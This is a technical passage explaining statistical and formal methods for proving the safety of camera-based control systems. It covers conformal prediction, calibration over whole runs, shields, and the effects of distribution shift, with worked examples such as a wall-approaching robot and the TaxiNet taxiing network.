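The braking studies use images of 32 by 32 pixels. The largest perception network has 1.73 million parameters and uses attention, the mechanism behind transformer models. At 10 decisions a second, Cai and colleagues proved 5,707 cells safe with an attention network and left 7.8 per cent undecided. The computation took about 3,600 GPU-hours.

For their main colour result, at 20 decisions a second, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the large attention network with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters. On the same small block of cells, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with the attention network in about 10 GPU-hours. But the attention network was better for driving, because its average distance error was 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the convolutional network.

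Both case studies have only two state variables, and Cai and colleagues warn that verification time could grow exponentially with the number of variables. The controller in the braking study also reads the car's true speed directly, so the camera supplies only one number.

Retraining the network adds to the work, because the proof here concerns the network's own weights. With a perception contract, the control claim still holds when the network changes. Mitra and colleagues list transferring proofs between versions of a network as an open problem.

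### Probabilities instead of images

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoided the limit on size by modelling the camera and the network together as a table of probabilities. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental 24-layer Boeing network that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels as input. Each image contains 216,000 numbers, 70 times as many as a colour image in the braking study.

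They divided the aircraft's position and heading into a few ranges, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, and counted how often the network returned each estimated range for each true one. When the true heading was in range 2, the network correctly returned 2 in 51.6 per cent of images and wrongly returned 0 in 37.7 per cent. Together with simple models of the aircraft and controller, these frequencies form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. PRISM, a tool for analysing such systems, then computes the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The number of frequencies depends on the number of ranges, not on the network or the image.

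The result is a probability of failure, not a bound on the error. Since the frequencies come from a limited sample, the researchers also compute confidence intervals for this probability. The intervals matter for rare errors. None of the 2,101 images in heading range 1 led to an estimate of 2, so the table gives this error a probability of zero, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of one in 700.

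The method assumes that the test images are sampled independently from the operating conditions, and that these conditions don't change. The Markov chain also draws each error independently of the previous one, so the probability of misreading range 2 as range 0 ten times in a row is about 1 in 17,000. But if low sun causes the error, it will probably recur in the next image, and ten errors in a row may be nearly as likely as one.

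The same assumption affects a safeguard that the researchers added. They derived rules from the network to identify images on which it is likely to be accurate, and 82.1 per cent of the images passed. When an image fails, the system takes another, and after too many failures it stops or enters a safe mode. In the model, each new image has an 82.1 per cent chance of passing, although a second photograph of the same glare would probably fail too.

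### Whether the model contains the real images

The proofs that use generators and geometry cover every image that the model can produce, and they apply to a real machine only if its camera stays within that set. Katz and colleagues note that a generator is unlikely to reproduce a recorded image exactly. A weaker condition is enough for safety. In each state, the network's estimate for the real image must equal its estimate for some image that the model can produce there. The set of these estimates is then a perception contract, and the open question is conformance, as it is for contracts that leave the camera unmodelled. ("Does the method close the perception gap or move it?" considers whether this is progress.)

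The evidence for this condition is indirect. For each training image, Katz and colleagues computed the distance to the closest image the generator can produce. On their scale, a distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one white pixel black. They used the share of training images within a chosen distance to measure how much of the data each generator covers, which helped them choose between generators. But a small distance between two images doesn't guarantee that the network's estimates for them will be similar. Earlier researchers had found sequences of small noise disturbances that made a taxiing network steer off the runway. A proof covering every image within a given distance of a generated one would account for such disturbances, and Katz and colleagues list combining generated images with noise as future work.

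Their data also came from a single 200 m stretch of one simulated runway, and they left other weather and times of day to later studies. The measure can't reveal conditions that are missing from the data.

Even the images that a generator can produce may lie outside the proof. Cai and colleagues drew each of their generator's four latent variables from a standard normal distribution in training, but verified only values within 0.01 of zero. All four variables fall in that range in about four of every billion random draws. Their proof therefore covers very little of the variation the generator learned, and almost no changes in scenery or light.

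Akinwande and colleagues use physical variables, which make such a restriction visible. Their world model also matched held-out images better. On colour images, it scored 0.82 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, while a GAN with 130 times as many parameters scored 0.49. These scores are averages over simulated images, and the researchers say no formal guarantee links the model to the camera it replaces.

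Some researchers build their models from real data. One method in the survey by Mitra and colleagues combines an ideal model of perception with noise learned from data, and its case studies include a small racing car. The guarantee holds only if the learned noise is realistic, and the method's developers plan to add a statistical bound on the modelling error. Another group predicts what a robot's camera will see next with a neural radiance field, a network that learns a scene from photographs and can render it from new viewpoints. The group uses the prediction in a control barrier function and leaves bounds on the rendering error to future work.

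An explicit model has a practical advantage even when it is incomplete, because engineers can inspect it. Anyone reading the landing model can see that it includes two runway edges but no parked vehicles, shadows or worn paint. A failed proof can also produce a state and image that lead to a crash. The image may be unrealistic, like those with artefacts that Katz and colleagues found, but engineers can check it by recreating the situation. Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found in a world model also occurred in the real system.

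A proof requires the camera model to cover every image that matters, but one realistic image is enough for a counterexample. If the wall robot's network returns 3 m for the ten-pixel stripe, an engineer can put the real robot 2 m from the wall and check whether it makes the same mistake. Even if the network passes on all nine images, the robot may fail when someone leans a ladder against the stripe.

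## Conformal sets of possible states

The bounds in the last two sections require either a limit on how steeply the error changes or a model of the camera, and engineers can rarely establish either for a real road. Conformal prediction needs neither. It treats the network as a black box and uses its errors on images with known true states to build a set that contains the true state with a probability the engineer chooses. The set misses the true state in a small share of cases, and the chosen probability holds only if new cases arise in the same way as the old ones.

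### From calibration errors to a radius

The most common version, split conformal prediction, takes a few lines of code. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain it for control engineers. Applied to the wall robot, it works like this:

1. Collect K images that played no part in training the network, and measure the true distance for each with a laser.
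2. Choose a score that grows with the seriousness of an error. Only overestimates endanger this robot, so the score can be d̂ − d.
3. Choose a failure probability δ and sort the K scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This is the radius q.
5. For each new estimate d̂, treat every distance from d̂ − q upwards as possible.

With 99 images and a failure probability δ of 5 per cent, the radius q is the 95th smallest score. If q is 0.4 m and the next estimate d̂ is 10 m, the robot acts as if the wall were 9.6 m away. The method guarantees that the true distance d is at least d̂ − q with probability at least 1 − δ.

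The proof uses only the order of the scores. If the new image's score and the 99 old ones all arise in the same way, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It is no larger than the 95th smallest old score exactly when it takes one of the first 95 places, which has probability 95 per cent. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the network, the number of pixels or the shape of the error distribution. If ties are impossible, the probability is also at most 1 − δ + 1/(K + 1), so 99 images give a set that contains the true state 95 to 96 per cent of the time.

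If there are too few images, the position in step 4 is greater than K and the radius is infinite. For the radius to be finite, K must be at least 1/δ − 1, which is 19 images for a 5 per cent level.

The phrase "equally likely to take any place" expresses the assumption of exchangeability, meaning that the scores have the same joint distribution in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. But the scores of 99 consecutive frames from one sunny drive and a new frame from next week's drive are not, because the old scores resemble each other more than they resemble the new one. The section "When calibration data do not match operation" covers such failures and their repairs.

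### What the percentage averages over

The guarantee is of marginal coverage, which means the probability is an average over all cases and need not hold for any particular kind of case. Suppose that 8 per cent of the wall robot's images show fog, both in the calibration data and in operation. The network overestimates the distance by at most 0.5 m in clear air, but always by 1.5 m in fog. With a failure probability of 10 per cent and many calibration images, the radius might be 0.4 m, which is within the range of the clear-air errors. The set then contains the true distance in about 98 per cent of clear images and in none of the foggy ones. Average coverage is 0.92 × 0.98, or about 90 per cent, as guaranteed.

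On a foggy morning, this robot keeps driving until it estimates that the wall is 2.4 m away, when the wall is actually 0.9 m away. No assumption has failed, because fog is as common in operation as in calibration. Setting the failure probability to 5 per cent would raise the radius to 1.5 m. The robot would then be safe in fog, but in clear air it would stop 3 to 3.5 m from the wall ("What wide bounds cost"). A separate radius for foggy images would avoid these early stops if the robot could recognise fog, but foggy and clear images would each need their own calibration set.

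The conformal guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, although an engineer usually has only one. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) point out that the ordinary guarantee strictly requires fresh calibration data for every new prediction. If a calibration set happens to contain few large errors, its radius will be too small for all later use. With 99 images and a 90 per cent target, about one calibration set in a hundred gives a radius that covers 82 per cent of new cases or fewer. Dixit, Mei and colleagues therefore calibrate at a stricter level, so that coverage reaches the target for 99 per cent of possible calibration sets. With 400 calibration cases and a target of 85 per cent, this means calibrating at about 89 per cent.

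### From one image to a whole run

A robot's safety depends on a long series of estimates. Suppose each set contains the true distance with 99.9 per cent probability and a run has 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten estimates a second. By the union bound, the probability that at least one set misses the true distance is at most 100 × 0.1 per cent, or 10 per cent, so the guarantee for the whole run is only 90 per cent. If the failures are independent, the true probability that every set is correct is close to this, at 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905. If failures come in clusters, it may be much higher, but we can't establish that from a guarantee for single steps.

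Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, describe the usual workaround, which is to calibrate each step separately at a stricter level. A 95 per cent guarantee over 100 steps requires a 99.95 per cent guarantee at each step. They warn that the bounds become too wide to be practical as runs get longer.

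Alternatively, each run can supply one score, the largest error at any of its steps. Suppose engineers record 99 runs and choose a failure level of 5 per cent. They sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the radius. With 95 per cent probability, the error stays within this radius throughout the next run. Errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because each run contributes only one score, but the runs must be exchangeable with each other. At a failure level of 0.1 per cent the method needs at least 999 runs, and with exactly 999 the radius is the largest error in any of them.

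| Failure level for a 100-step run | Fewest calibration runs, each step separately | Fewest calibration runs, largest error per run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999 | 9 |
| 5% | 1,999 | 19 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 99,999 | 999 |

Even so, a 0.1 per cent level is modest. It allows one violation of the bound in 1,000 ten-second runs, or just under three hours of driving, and recording the 999 runs it requires takes about as long. At any level, to guarantee a given average time between violations, engineers have to record at least about that much driving.

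### Barrier functions with a calibrated radius

A conformal radius q that covers a whole run can serve as the error bound ε in the barrier methods described earlier. Their theorems guarantee safety for every error up to ε, so the machine stays safe in every run in which the error stays within q, and therefore with probability at least 1 − δ. The wall robot's rule becomes v ≤ 0.5(d̂ − 2 − q).

In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) consider learned perception with random sensor noise of unknown distribution. They use conformal prediction to quantify the errors in the state estimates and design the controller around the result. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, describe this work as giving end-to-end probabilistic guarantees through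 barrier functions, with conformal bounds that hold uniformly over time.

*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) works out a theorem of this kind in full. A control barrier-value function is a barrier function computed by solving a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance. Because the game includes the motors' limits, a suitable command exists wherever the function is non-negative.

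Their method records calibration runs with the true state, scores each run by its largest error at the sampling times, and sets the radius to a conformal quantile of the scores. The error may grow between sampling times, so the radius grows too, at a rate that the engineer must bound. An estimate counts as safe only if every state within the radius is safe, which has the same effect as enlarging each obstacle. The computer solves the game for the estimated state, with the estimator's errors as part of the disturbance. The theorem guarantees that the true state stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the chosen failure level, provided that the true state starts out safe, the estimate starts in the certified set and the commands obey the barrier condition. The proof uses probability only to bound the chance that the errors exceed the radius at some sampling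 time, and is otherwise a worst-case argument.

Jahanshahi and Chen simulated a point that moves between circular obstacles and is steered through its acceleration. The sensors measured its position with an error of up to 0.1 on each axis, and a simple estimator computed its velocity. With 500 calibration runs and a 5 per cent failure level, the radius of the conformal set was the 476th smallest score, 0.0742. They report that more than 95 per cent of runs were safe, and attribute the excess to worst-case assumptions elsewhere in the method. The simulation contains no camera or neural network, so it tests the control theory but not learned perception.

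One constant in the simulation does not fit the theorem. It limits the growth of the error to 0.0146 per second, but the estimator multiplies the position noise by two, so noise alone can change the error by 0.2 per second. Because the samples are only 0.02 seconds apart, a correct constant would widen the radius by at most about 0.01.

The calibration score compares the estimate with the full true state, including velocity, so the method works only where some other system can record that state, as Jahanshahi and Chen acknowledge. The calibration runs must also use the final controller, but that controller includes the radius that calibration sets, so they recalibrate until the radius stops changing. In their example the commands don't affect the estimation error, so the simulation doesn't show whether the radius would settle in cases where the commands do affect it.

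### One score for a whole room

Dixit and colleagues avoid the dependence on the controller by taking the worst case over positions instead of over the steps of a run. Their robot walks through rooms it has never visited. It knows its own position, and the unknown part of the state is where the furniture stands. A pretrained network, 3DETR, draws boxes around the objects it detects. The score for a room is the smallest amount by which the boxes must grow to cover all the objects, whatever position the robot views them from. In practice the researchers check a fixed sample of positions and count only objects in the robot's field of view.

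A new room's score then exceeds the radius with probability at most ε, whatever route the robot takes. If the planner is safe whenever its map of free space is correct, the probability of a collision in a new room is also at most ε. Any planner with this property will do, and it can be changed without recalibration.

Covering all positions at once also lets the robot combine views. If the enlarged boxes are correct from every viewpoint, each object lies inside the boxes from all of them, so the robot needs to avoid only the places inside the boxes from every view so far. The boxes start out very large, but the region to avoid shrinks within a few steps.

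In 100 simulated rooms with one to five chairs, the robot never collided, though it reached its goal slightly less often than with the alternatives. The researchers then tested a four-legged Unitree Go1 in an 8 by 8 m room with 30 arrangements of chairs. For a target of 85 per cent, the radius was 0.73 m, and the robot stayed safe in 27 of the 30 trials. They also tried a radius calibrated on the average over positions, which was only 0.02 m. With it, the robot misjudged some occupied space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

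The size of that difference is better evidence than the 27 safe trials, because a robot with a true safety rate of 80 per cent would complete at least 27 of 30 trials safely about one time in eight. The radius came from simulated rooms, so the guarantee covers the laboratory only if real chairs and depth images produce errors like the simulated ones. The guarantee also assumes that the obstacles don't move.

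### A separate radius for each region

A single radius for a whole run has to cover the largest error in that run. Suppose the wall robot's network can be wrong by 1.5 m when the robot is more than 5 m from the wall, but by at most 0.25 m when it is closer. A verifier that allows a 1.5 m error everywhere rejects the rule v = 0.5(d̂ − 2.3), because at a true distance of 2 m the estimate could be 3.5 m. With a separate bound for each region, the rule passes, because it tolerates an overestimate of 0.3 m at the boundary and far more farther away (see the section on perception contracts).

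Geng and colleagues divide the state space into boxes and score each run by its largest error inside each box. They give each box its own failure level, and the levels add up to α, the total the engineer has chosen. They then apply the union bound over fewer than ten boxes instead of over 50 or 90 steps. This gives a function H(s), the permitted error at each state s, and with probability at least 1 − α the error stays below H(s) at every step of a run.

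H(s) therefore defines a perception contract, the set of estimates within H(s) of the true value. The probability of meeting this contract covers a complete run, whereas the precision that Hsieh and colleagues measured for their lane-keeping contracts is a probability for single images. To check correctness, the program Verisig computes every state the machine could reach with errors up to H(s). By the theorem, the true path stays inside these reachable sets with probability at least 1 − α.

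The choice of boxes affects how tight the result is. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, searches for boxes and failure levels that keep the radii small, especially early in a run and in regions the machine visits often. The search uses different runs from those that set the radii, because boxes chosen to fit the calibration errors would make those errors unrepresentative of new ones.

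One test used Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images of 400 by 600 pixels. The researchers simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, using 500 to choose the boxes, 1,500 to set the radii and 2,000 to test them. They compared their method with one whose bound varies with time instead of state. At a 95 per cent level, the reachable sets over the whole run had a total width of 4.36 with seven boxes, against 5.51 for the best time-based bound. The bounds held in 95.2 per cent of test runs for their method and 94.2 per cent for the time-based one, whose shortfall of 0.8 points is within the variation that samples of this size produce. Their method took 256 hours of computing time, against 48 for the time-based one.

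Dividing the state space helped very little for a one-tenth-scale car that used laser range measurements to take a corner. Over 50 steps, the verifier showed that the car stays about 21 cm from the walls, compared with 20 cm for the time-based bound, and the reachable areas differed by less than 1 per cent. Dividing the state space helps when errors vary strongly with the state and the time-based bound cannot capture that variation. The union bound over boxes also reduces the gain, and here the bounds covered more than 97 per cent of test runs, although the target was 95.

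### Shields that check every possible state

Some perception networks sort images into classes instead of returning a number. The score can then be one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, and the conformal set contains every class with a high enough probability. The set may contain one class for a clear image and several for a blurred one.

Scarbro and colleagues use conformal sets of possible states for an aircraft following the centreline of a taxiway. They divide its position into five ranges and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. A shield is a table that lists the permitted actions (left, right or straight on) for each state. It permits an action if the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within five steps is at most λ, assuming the best decisions afterwards. When perception returns a set of states, the aircraft may take only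 the actions that the table permits in all of them.

Their theorem assumes perfect perception. If the aircraft starts in a safe state and always has a permitted action, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. This is a weak guarantee, since even with λ = 0.1, the strictest value they tested, the limit after 30 steps is 96 per cent. For imperfect perception they aim for a weaker property, that each chosen action is probably safe if perception is perfect from then on. They do not prove this either, because the calibration images don't come from runs of the shielded aircraft. Even with that property, the sets' guarantee would apply to each image separately. If each set is valid with 99 per cent probability, the union bound guarantees only that all the sets over 30 steps are valid with probability at least 70 per cent.

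Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield with a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. They collected 5,500 camera images and used 15 per cent of them for calibration. They computed the probabilities of failure and success by the same method as Păsăreanu and colleagues, but from counts of how often the network returned each set for each true state, so they too assumed that errors in successive images are independent.

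The conformal shield generally made failure less likely than a shield that trusts a single estimate. But it also introduced a new outcome, in which the aircraft gets stuck because no single action is permitted in every state in the set, and has to stop or call for help. With 95 per cent sets this was rare, and the aircraft completed its run more often than with the single-estimate shield. With 99 and 99.5 per cent sets the aircraft was very likely to get stuck, so the failure rate was lower partly because some aircraft had stopped taxiing.

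### Learned inverse contracts

An inverse perception contract also maps an estimate to a set of possible true values, but *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* uses a different kind of guarantee. A small neural network takes the machine's state and the perception system's estimate, and returns the centre and shape of an ellipsoid. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value, and also large ones, since an ellipsoid that covers everything would never miss. The size of the set therefore varies between estimates, whereas the basic conformal method uses the same radius everywhere.

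The guarantee comes from statistical learning theory. With N training examples and a network of p parameters, and with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Nε²), the probability that the ellipsoid misses the true value is at most

(average training loss) + (12L/α)√(p/N) + ε.

Here L limits how fast the ellipsoid's fit to an example can change with the network's parameters, and α is a setting of the loss function, not a failure level. The middle term is large for realistic networks. The researchers had 5,000 examples, and their layer sizes imply about 11,000 parameters, so √(p/N) is about 1.5. They don't report L, and unless L/α is below about 0.06, the bound on the probability exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

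The conformal guarantee avoids this problem because it uses examples the network has never seen and doesn't depend on how the network was built. It needs no constant like L, and the engineer sets the failure level in advance. The learning-theory bound's one advantage, in principle, is that it needs no separate calibration data. Both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and in this form both hold on average over single measurements.

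The researchers tested their method on a quadcopter that had to land on a pad without knowing the pad's position. A camera read a printed marker on the pad, and a motion-capture system supplied the quadcopter's own state. Most of the perception error arose because the two systems were not synchronised. The quadcopter landed only if the ellipsoid fitted inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high, and otherwise flew closer and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials. The quadcopter missed the pad's target box in nine of ten trials when it used the same procedure with a tiny fixed ellipsoid, which amounts to trusting the camera.

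In flight tests, the learned ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19 per cent of measurements. When the researchers increased the lag between the camera and the motion-capture system, the miss rate rose to 11.05 per cent. The sets were tight, but their accuracy depended on a camera setting that a safety argument would not normally mention.

A low average miss rate also does not guarantee a low miss rate at landing, because the quadcopter lands on the first measurement with a small enough ellipsoid. If a tenth of all ellipsoids are small enough and all the misses are among them, a miss rate of 0.19 per cent over all measurements becomes 1.9 per cent over landings. Marginal coverage fails here as it did for the wall robot in fog, except that the landing rule itself picks out the group where the errors may be concentrated.

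Conformal prediction could remove this weakness while keeping the learned ellipsoids. For each measurement in a calibration flight, engineers would compute the factor by which the ellipsoid must grow to reach the true position. The largest factor in the flight would be that flight's score. If calibration flights and later flights follow the same procedure, enlarging every ellipsoid by the conformal quantile of these scores guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the ellipsoids contain the true position throughout a later flight, whichever measurement triggers the landing.

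## When calibration data do not match operation

A conformal radius holds for new cases that arise in the same way as the calibration cases. Conditions can change after calibration, for example with the season or as a camera ages. A new controller can also take the machine to states that the calibration runs never visited. Even when nothing changes, coverage can be good on average while the set is almost always wrong for some group of cases. Methods exist to address all three problems, but each needs information that ordinary conformal prediction does not.

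### When the world changes

The wall robot from the previous section has a network that is wrong by 1.5 m in fog, so its radius of 0.4 m reaches 90 per cent coverage only because fog is rare. If the robot moves to a harbour where half the images are foggy, coverage drops to 49 per cent. The network makes the same errors as before in each kind of weather, and only the mix of weather has changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the frequencies of the inputs change while the relation between an input and the correct output stays the same.

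A knock to the camera changes what each image means. If the camera now points one degree higher, an image that used to mean 5 m means some other distance, and the errors measured during calibration no longer apply. The quadcopter in the landing tests had this problem when the lag between its camera and the motion-capture system grew. Moving from simulation to a real building can change both the mix of images and their meaning. Dixit and colleagues made such a move when they used a radius from simulated rooms on their walking robot.

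### When the controller changes

Suppose the wall robot's engineers calibrate with a cautious rule, v = 0.25(d̂ − 5), which stops the robot about 5 m from the wall. They record 999 runs. Beyond 4 m the network is never wrong by more than 0.3 m, so they set the radius to 0.3 m. Closer than 4 m, the edges of the wall leave the camera's view and the network overestimates the distance by 3 m, but no calibration run gets that close.

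The engineers then install the faster rule that a radius of 0.3 m seems to justify, v = 0.5(d̂ − 2.3). When the robot passes the 4 m mark, its estimate jumps to 7 m and it speeds up to about 2.3 m/s. It slows down as the estimate falls, but at the wall the estimate is still 3 m, and the robot hits it at 0.35 m/s. The error stayed within the radius in every calibration run but exceeds it in every new run. More calibration runs with the cautious rule would not have helped.

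Recalibrating on the new runs gives a radius of 3 m and the rule v = 0.5(d̂ − 5). The robot again stops at about 5 m and is safe. But if the engineers recalibrate on these safe runs, the radius falls back to 0.3 m and the next robot hits the wall. Repeating the procedure alternates between the two rules indefinitely.

Dixit and colleagues point out that calibration causes this problem even if nobody means to change the controller, because a controller that uses calibrated perception behaves differently from the one that collected the data. Their remedy is to calibrate on the worst error over all positions in a room, which would give the wall robot a radius of 3 m whatever rule it follows. In their simulations, a radius calibrated on the average over positions missed obstacles more often than intended at every failure level they tried, while the worst-case radius stayed within the intended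 rate. The remedy covers changes in the robot's positions, but the rooms must still resemble the calibration rooms.

The same problem arises when a robot's behaviour affects how the people around it move. Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, put conformal sets around the predicted paths of nearby agents. They assume that the robot's actions don't change how those agents move. They argue that this is roughly true of a car that drives in a socially acceptable way, and leave a full treatment to later work.

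### Calibrating in rounds

If the effect of a controller change is limited, engineers can move to a less cautious controller in steps and keep a guarantee at each one. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, worked this out for a robot among other agents. In round j the robot runs with radius r_j, and the engineers compute the conformal quantile q_j of the errors in those runs. That quantile is valid for the current controller only. For the next one they add an allowance for how much the errors can grow:

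r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|.

The constant κ limits how much the error in a run can change per unit change in the radius. If κ is below 1, the smallest next radius that allows for this change is (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ) when the radius shrinks and (q_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ) when it grows, where r_j is the current radius and q_j is the error quantile. For example, if r_j = 1 m, q_j = 0.5 m and κ = 0.25, the next radius is 0.6 m. With high confidence over the calibration runs, the new radius covers the next run's error with the chosen probability.

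The method gives a guarantee only if κ is finite. No finite κ exists for the wall robot, because its largest error jumps from 0.3 m to 3 m as soon as a smaller radius lets it pass the 4 m mark. The theorem excludes such jumps by assuming that the agents' motion and the planner respond smoothly, an assumption similar to the one behind the slope-based bounds. The theoretical value of κ can be very large for long runs, and the researchers suggest estimating part of it from data. The method also requires a first radius that is already safe.

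In one of their simulations, a car passes a pedestrian who steers away from it, while the car's predictor expects the pedestrian to walk straight. The target was 90 per cent coverage. A radius fixed at the start, about 0.54 m, contained the pedestrian's path in almost no runs once the car drove according to it. Recalibrating each round without the allowance also brought coverage close to zero in the early rounds, but it then recovered. With the allowance, coverage stayed on target and the radius settled near 0.78 m.

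The second simulation, of a quadcopter among five others, was much less informative. No method led to a collision, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and reacted little to the change of controller. The researchers set κ to 0.6, although their proof that the radius converges requires a value below 1/3. The radius still settled at about 1 m.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) later applies the same rule to control barrier functions, with errors in the model of the machine's motion instead of perception errors. It first gives an example in which a single calibration fails. The system's position x must stay at or above zero, and the model predicts that a positive command raises x when it actually lowers x. The calibration controller only gives negative commands, so every calibration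 run is safe. The barrier filter then uses the conformal radius as its margin and issues a positive command to move x away from the limit, which makes every run cross it.

They also simulated a robot in a maze of 17 circular obstacles, where the model error grows near the obstacles. The target was again 90 per cent:

| Calibration | Runs in which the error stayed within the margin | Collision-free runs |
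|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 66.8% | 100% |
| Every round, no allowance | 87.2% | 100% |
| Every round, with allowance | 99.8% | 100% |

Losing coverage therefore doesn't always cause a crash. A barrier margin guards against errors in the most harmful direction, and the errors in this maze apparently weren't that harmful. But the safety record of the first two methods comes from one maze, and their guarantee no longer applies.

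Collecting data in rounds is a problem when a crash would destroy the machine. The pedestrian study used 1,000 runs per round with a failure level of 10 per cent, so the guarantee allows about 100 unsafe runs in every round. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a road engineers would need a much lower failure level, and therefore far more runs per round.

### What no method can guarantee for every image

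The ordinary conformal guarantee holds on average over all cases, but a guarantee for the current camera image would be more useful. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that limits such guarantees. If a method guarantees, for every possible distribution of the data, that its set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − δ at almost every individual input, then its sets have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly. For the wall robot, such a set would give it no information about the distance.

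An input that can vary continuously almost never occurs twice, so the calibration data contain no error measurement for the exact current image. Without further assumptions, the network could be very wrong on that image and accurate on all others.

The theorem rules out a guarantee at each input when the data are finite, the sets have finite expected length, and nothing is assumed about the distribution. If errors vary smoothly between similar images, some methods approach coverage at each image as the data grow. The theorem also doesn't apply to an input that takes only a few values, such as a weather label. A particular network's sets may still be right 95 per cent of the time on every image, but the calibration data alone can't prove it.

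Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker goal, coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a share s of all cases. Ordinary conformal prediction can achieve this if it is run at the stricter failure level δ × s. For 95 per cent coverage in every subgroup of at least 10 per cent, it must fail in at most 0.5 per cent of cases overall, because a subgroup of that size failing more than 5 per cent of the time would push the overall rate above 0.5 per cent. The wall robot would then get its 1.5 m radius and drive as cautiously in clear air as in fog. Barber and colleagues prove that no method without assumptions can do essentially better if it must protect every conceivable subgroup.

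### Separate radii for known groups

Engineers can avoid this obstacle by naming the groups in advance. If group k has K_k calibration scores, its radius q_k is the ⌈(K_k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest of them. An image that belongs to several groups gets the largest of their radii, with a small correction to the level. At a 10 per cent level, the wall robot's radius is 1.5 m in fog and at most 0.5 m in clear air. In fog, the robot stops when the estimated distance is 3.5 m, which corresponds to a true distance of 2 m.

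Guarantees of this type also hold under any covariate shift that changes only the weight of each group, as *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) explains for a different application. For example, if fog becomes six times as common, both of the robot's radii remain valid.

The robot has to recognise which group an image belongs to while it is driving. If it uses a fog detector for this, engineers should sort the calibration images with the same detector. The guarantee then holds for images the detector labels foggy and for images it labels clear, with any foggy images it misses counted as clear. The guarantee does not cover snow if the calibration data included none.

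Each group also needs enough data of its own. At a failure level of 0.1 per cent, each needs at least 999 runs, so ten kinds of weather at ten times of day need about 100,000 runs in total. The impossibility result also limits very rich collections of groups. For example, each image could have its own group, containing all the images that resemble it pixel by pixel. For images of 393,216 numbers, treated as continuous, Barber and colleagues' theorem implies that using these groups gains essentially nothing over the trivial method unless there are more than about 196,000 examples.

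The guarantee for each group is still an average over that group. With a 90 per cent radius for fog, the perception error may exceed the radius on one in ten foggy approaches, and those approaches may all be in the thickest fog.

### Reweighting the calibration data

If engineers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can count some calibration cases more than others. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, describe the method, which Tibshirani and others introduced in 2019. Each input x gets the weight

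w(x) = (probability density of x in operation) / (probability density of x in calibration).

The radius is the smallest q such that calibration cases with scores up to q have at least a fraction 1 − δ of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight. In the harbour, a foggy image has a weight of 0.5/0.08 = 6.25 and a clear one has a weight of 0.5/0.92 ≈ 0.54. With these weights, foggy images account for half the total weight, and the radius rises from 0.4 m to 1.5 m.

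The guarantee has the same form as the ordinary one and applies at the moment of use. It assumes that the relationship between the input and the true state hasn't changed, so it doesn't hold if the camera has tilted. It also requires correct weights. If the engineers expect fog in 9 per cent of images but it appears in 50 per cent, the radius stays at or below 0.5 m and coverage is about 50 per cent. They can check the forecast when the input is a single weather variable, but with whole images they would have to estimate a density ratio over hundreds of thousands of numbers. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls this ill-posed in high dimensions and notes that errors in the estimate void the guarantee.

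Reweighting can't help the wall robot with its new controller either, because the cautious runs never come closer than 4.7 m to the wall and so contain no data on the last 4 m. The robot needs calibration runs that at least sometimes go where the new controller takes it.

Prinster and colleagues extend the method to feedback, where a system chooses its next input based on earlier results and so causes the shift itself. They prove that a valid conformal set exists for any joint distribution of the data that has a density. Computing the set requires that density and a sum over all orderings of the data, and 20 data points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. They derive practical versions for cases in which the system's selection rule is known and only the inputs shift, and test them on simulated protein design and on active learning, where a model picks its own training examples. A robot's controller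 is also known, but the robot's next image depends on the world as well, and the world's probabilities are unknown.

### Allowing for a bounded shift

Engineers can assume a limit on the size of the shift without describing the shift itself. Let ρ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the calibration and operating distributions give to any event. To keep coverage at 1 − δ, *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) takes the quantile at level 1 − δ + ρ instead of 1 − δ.

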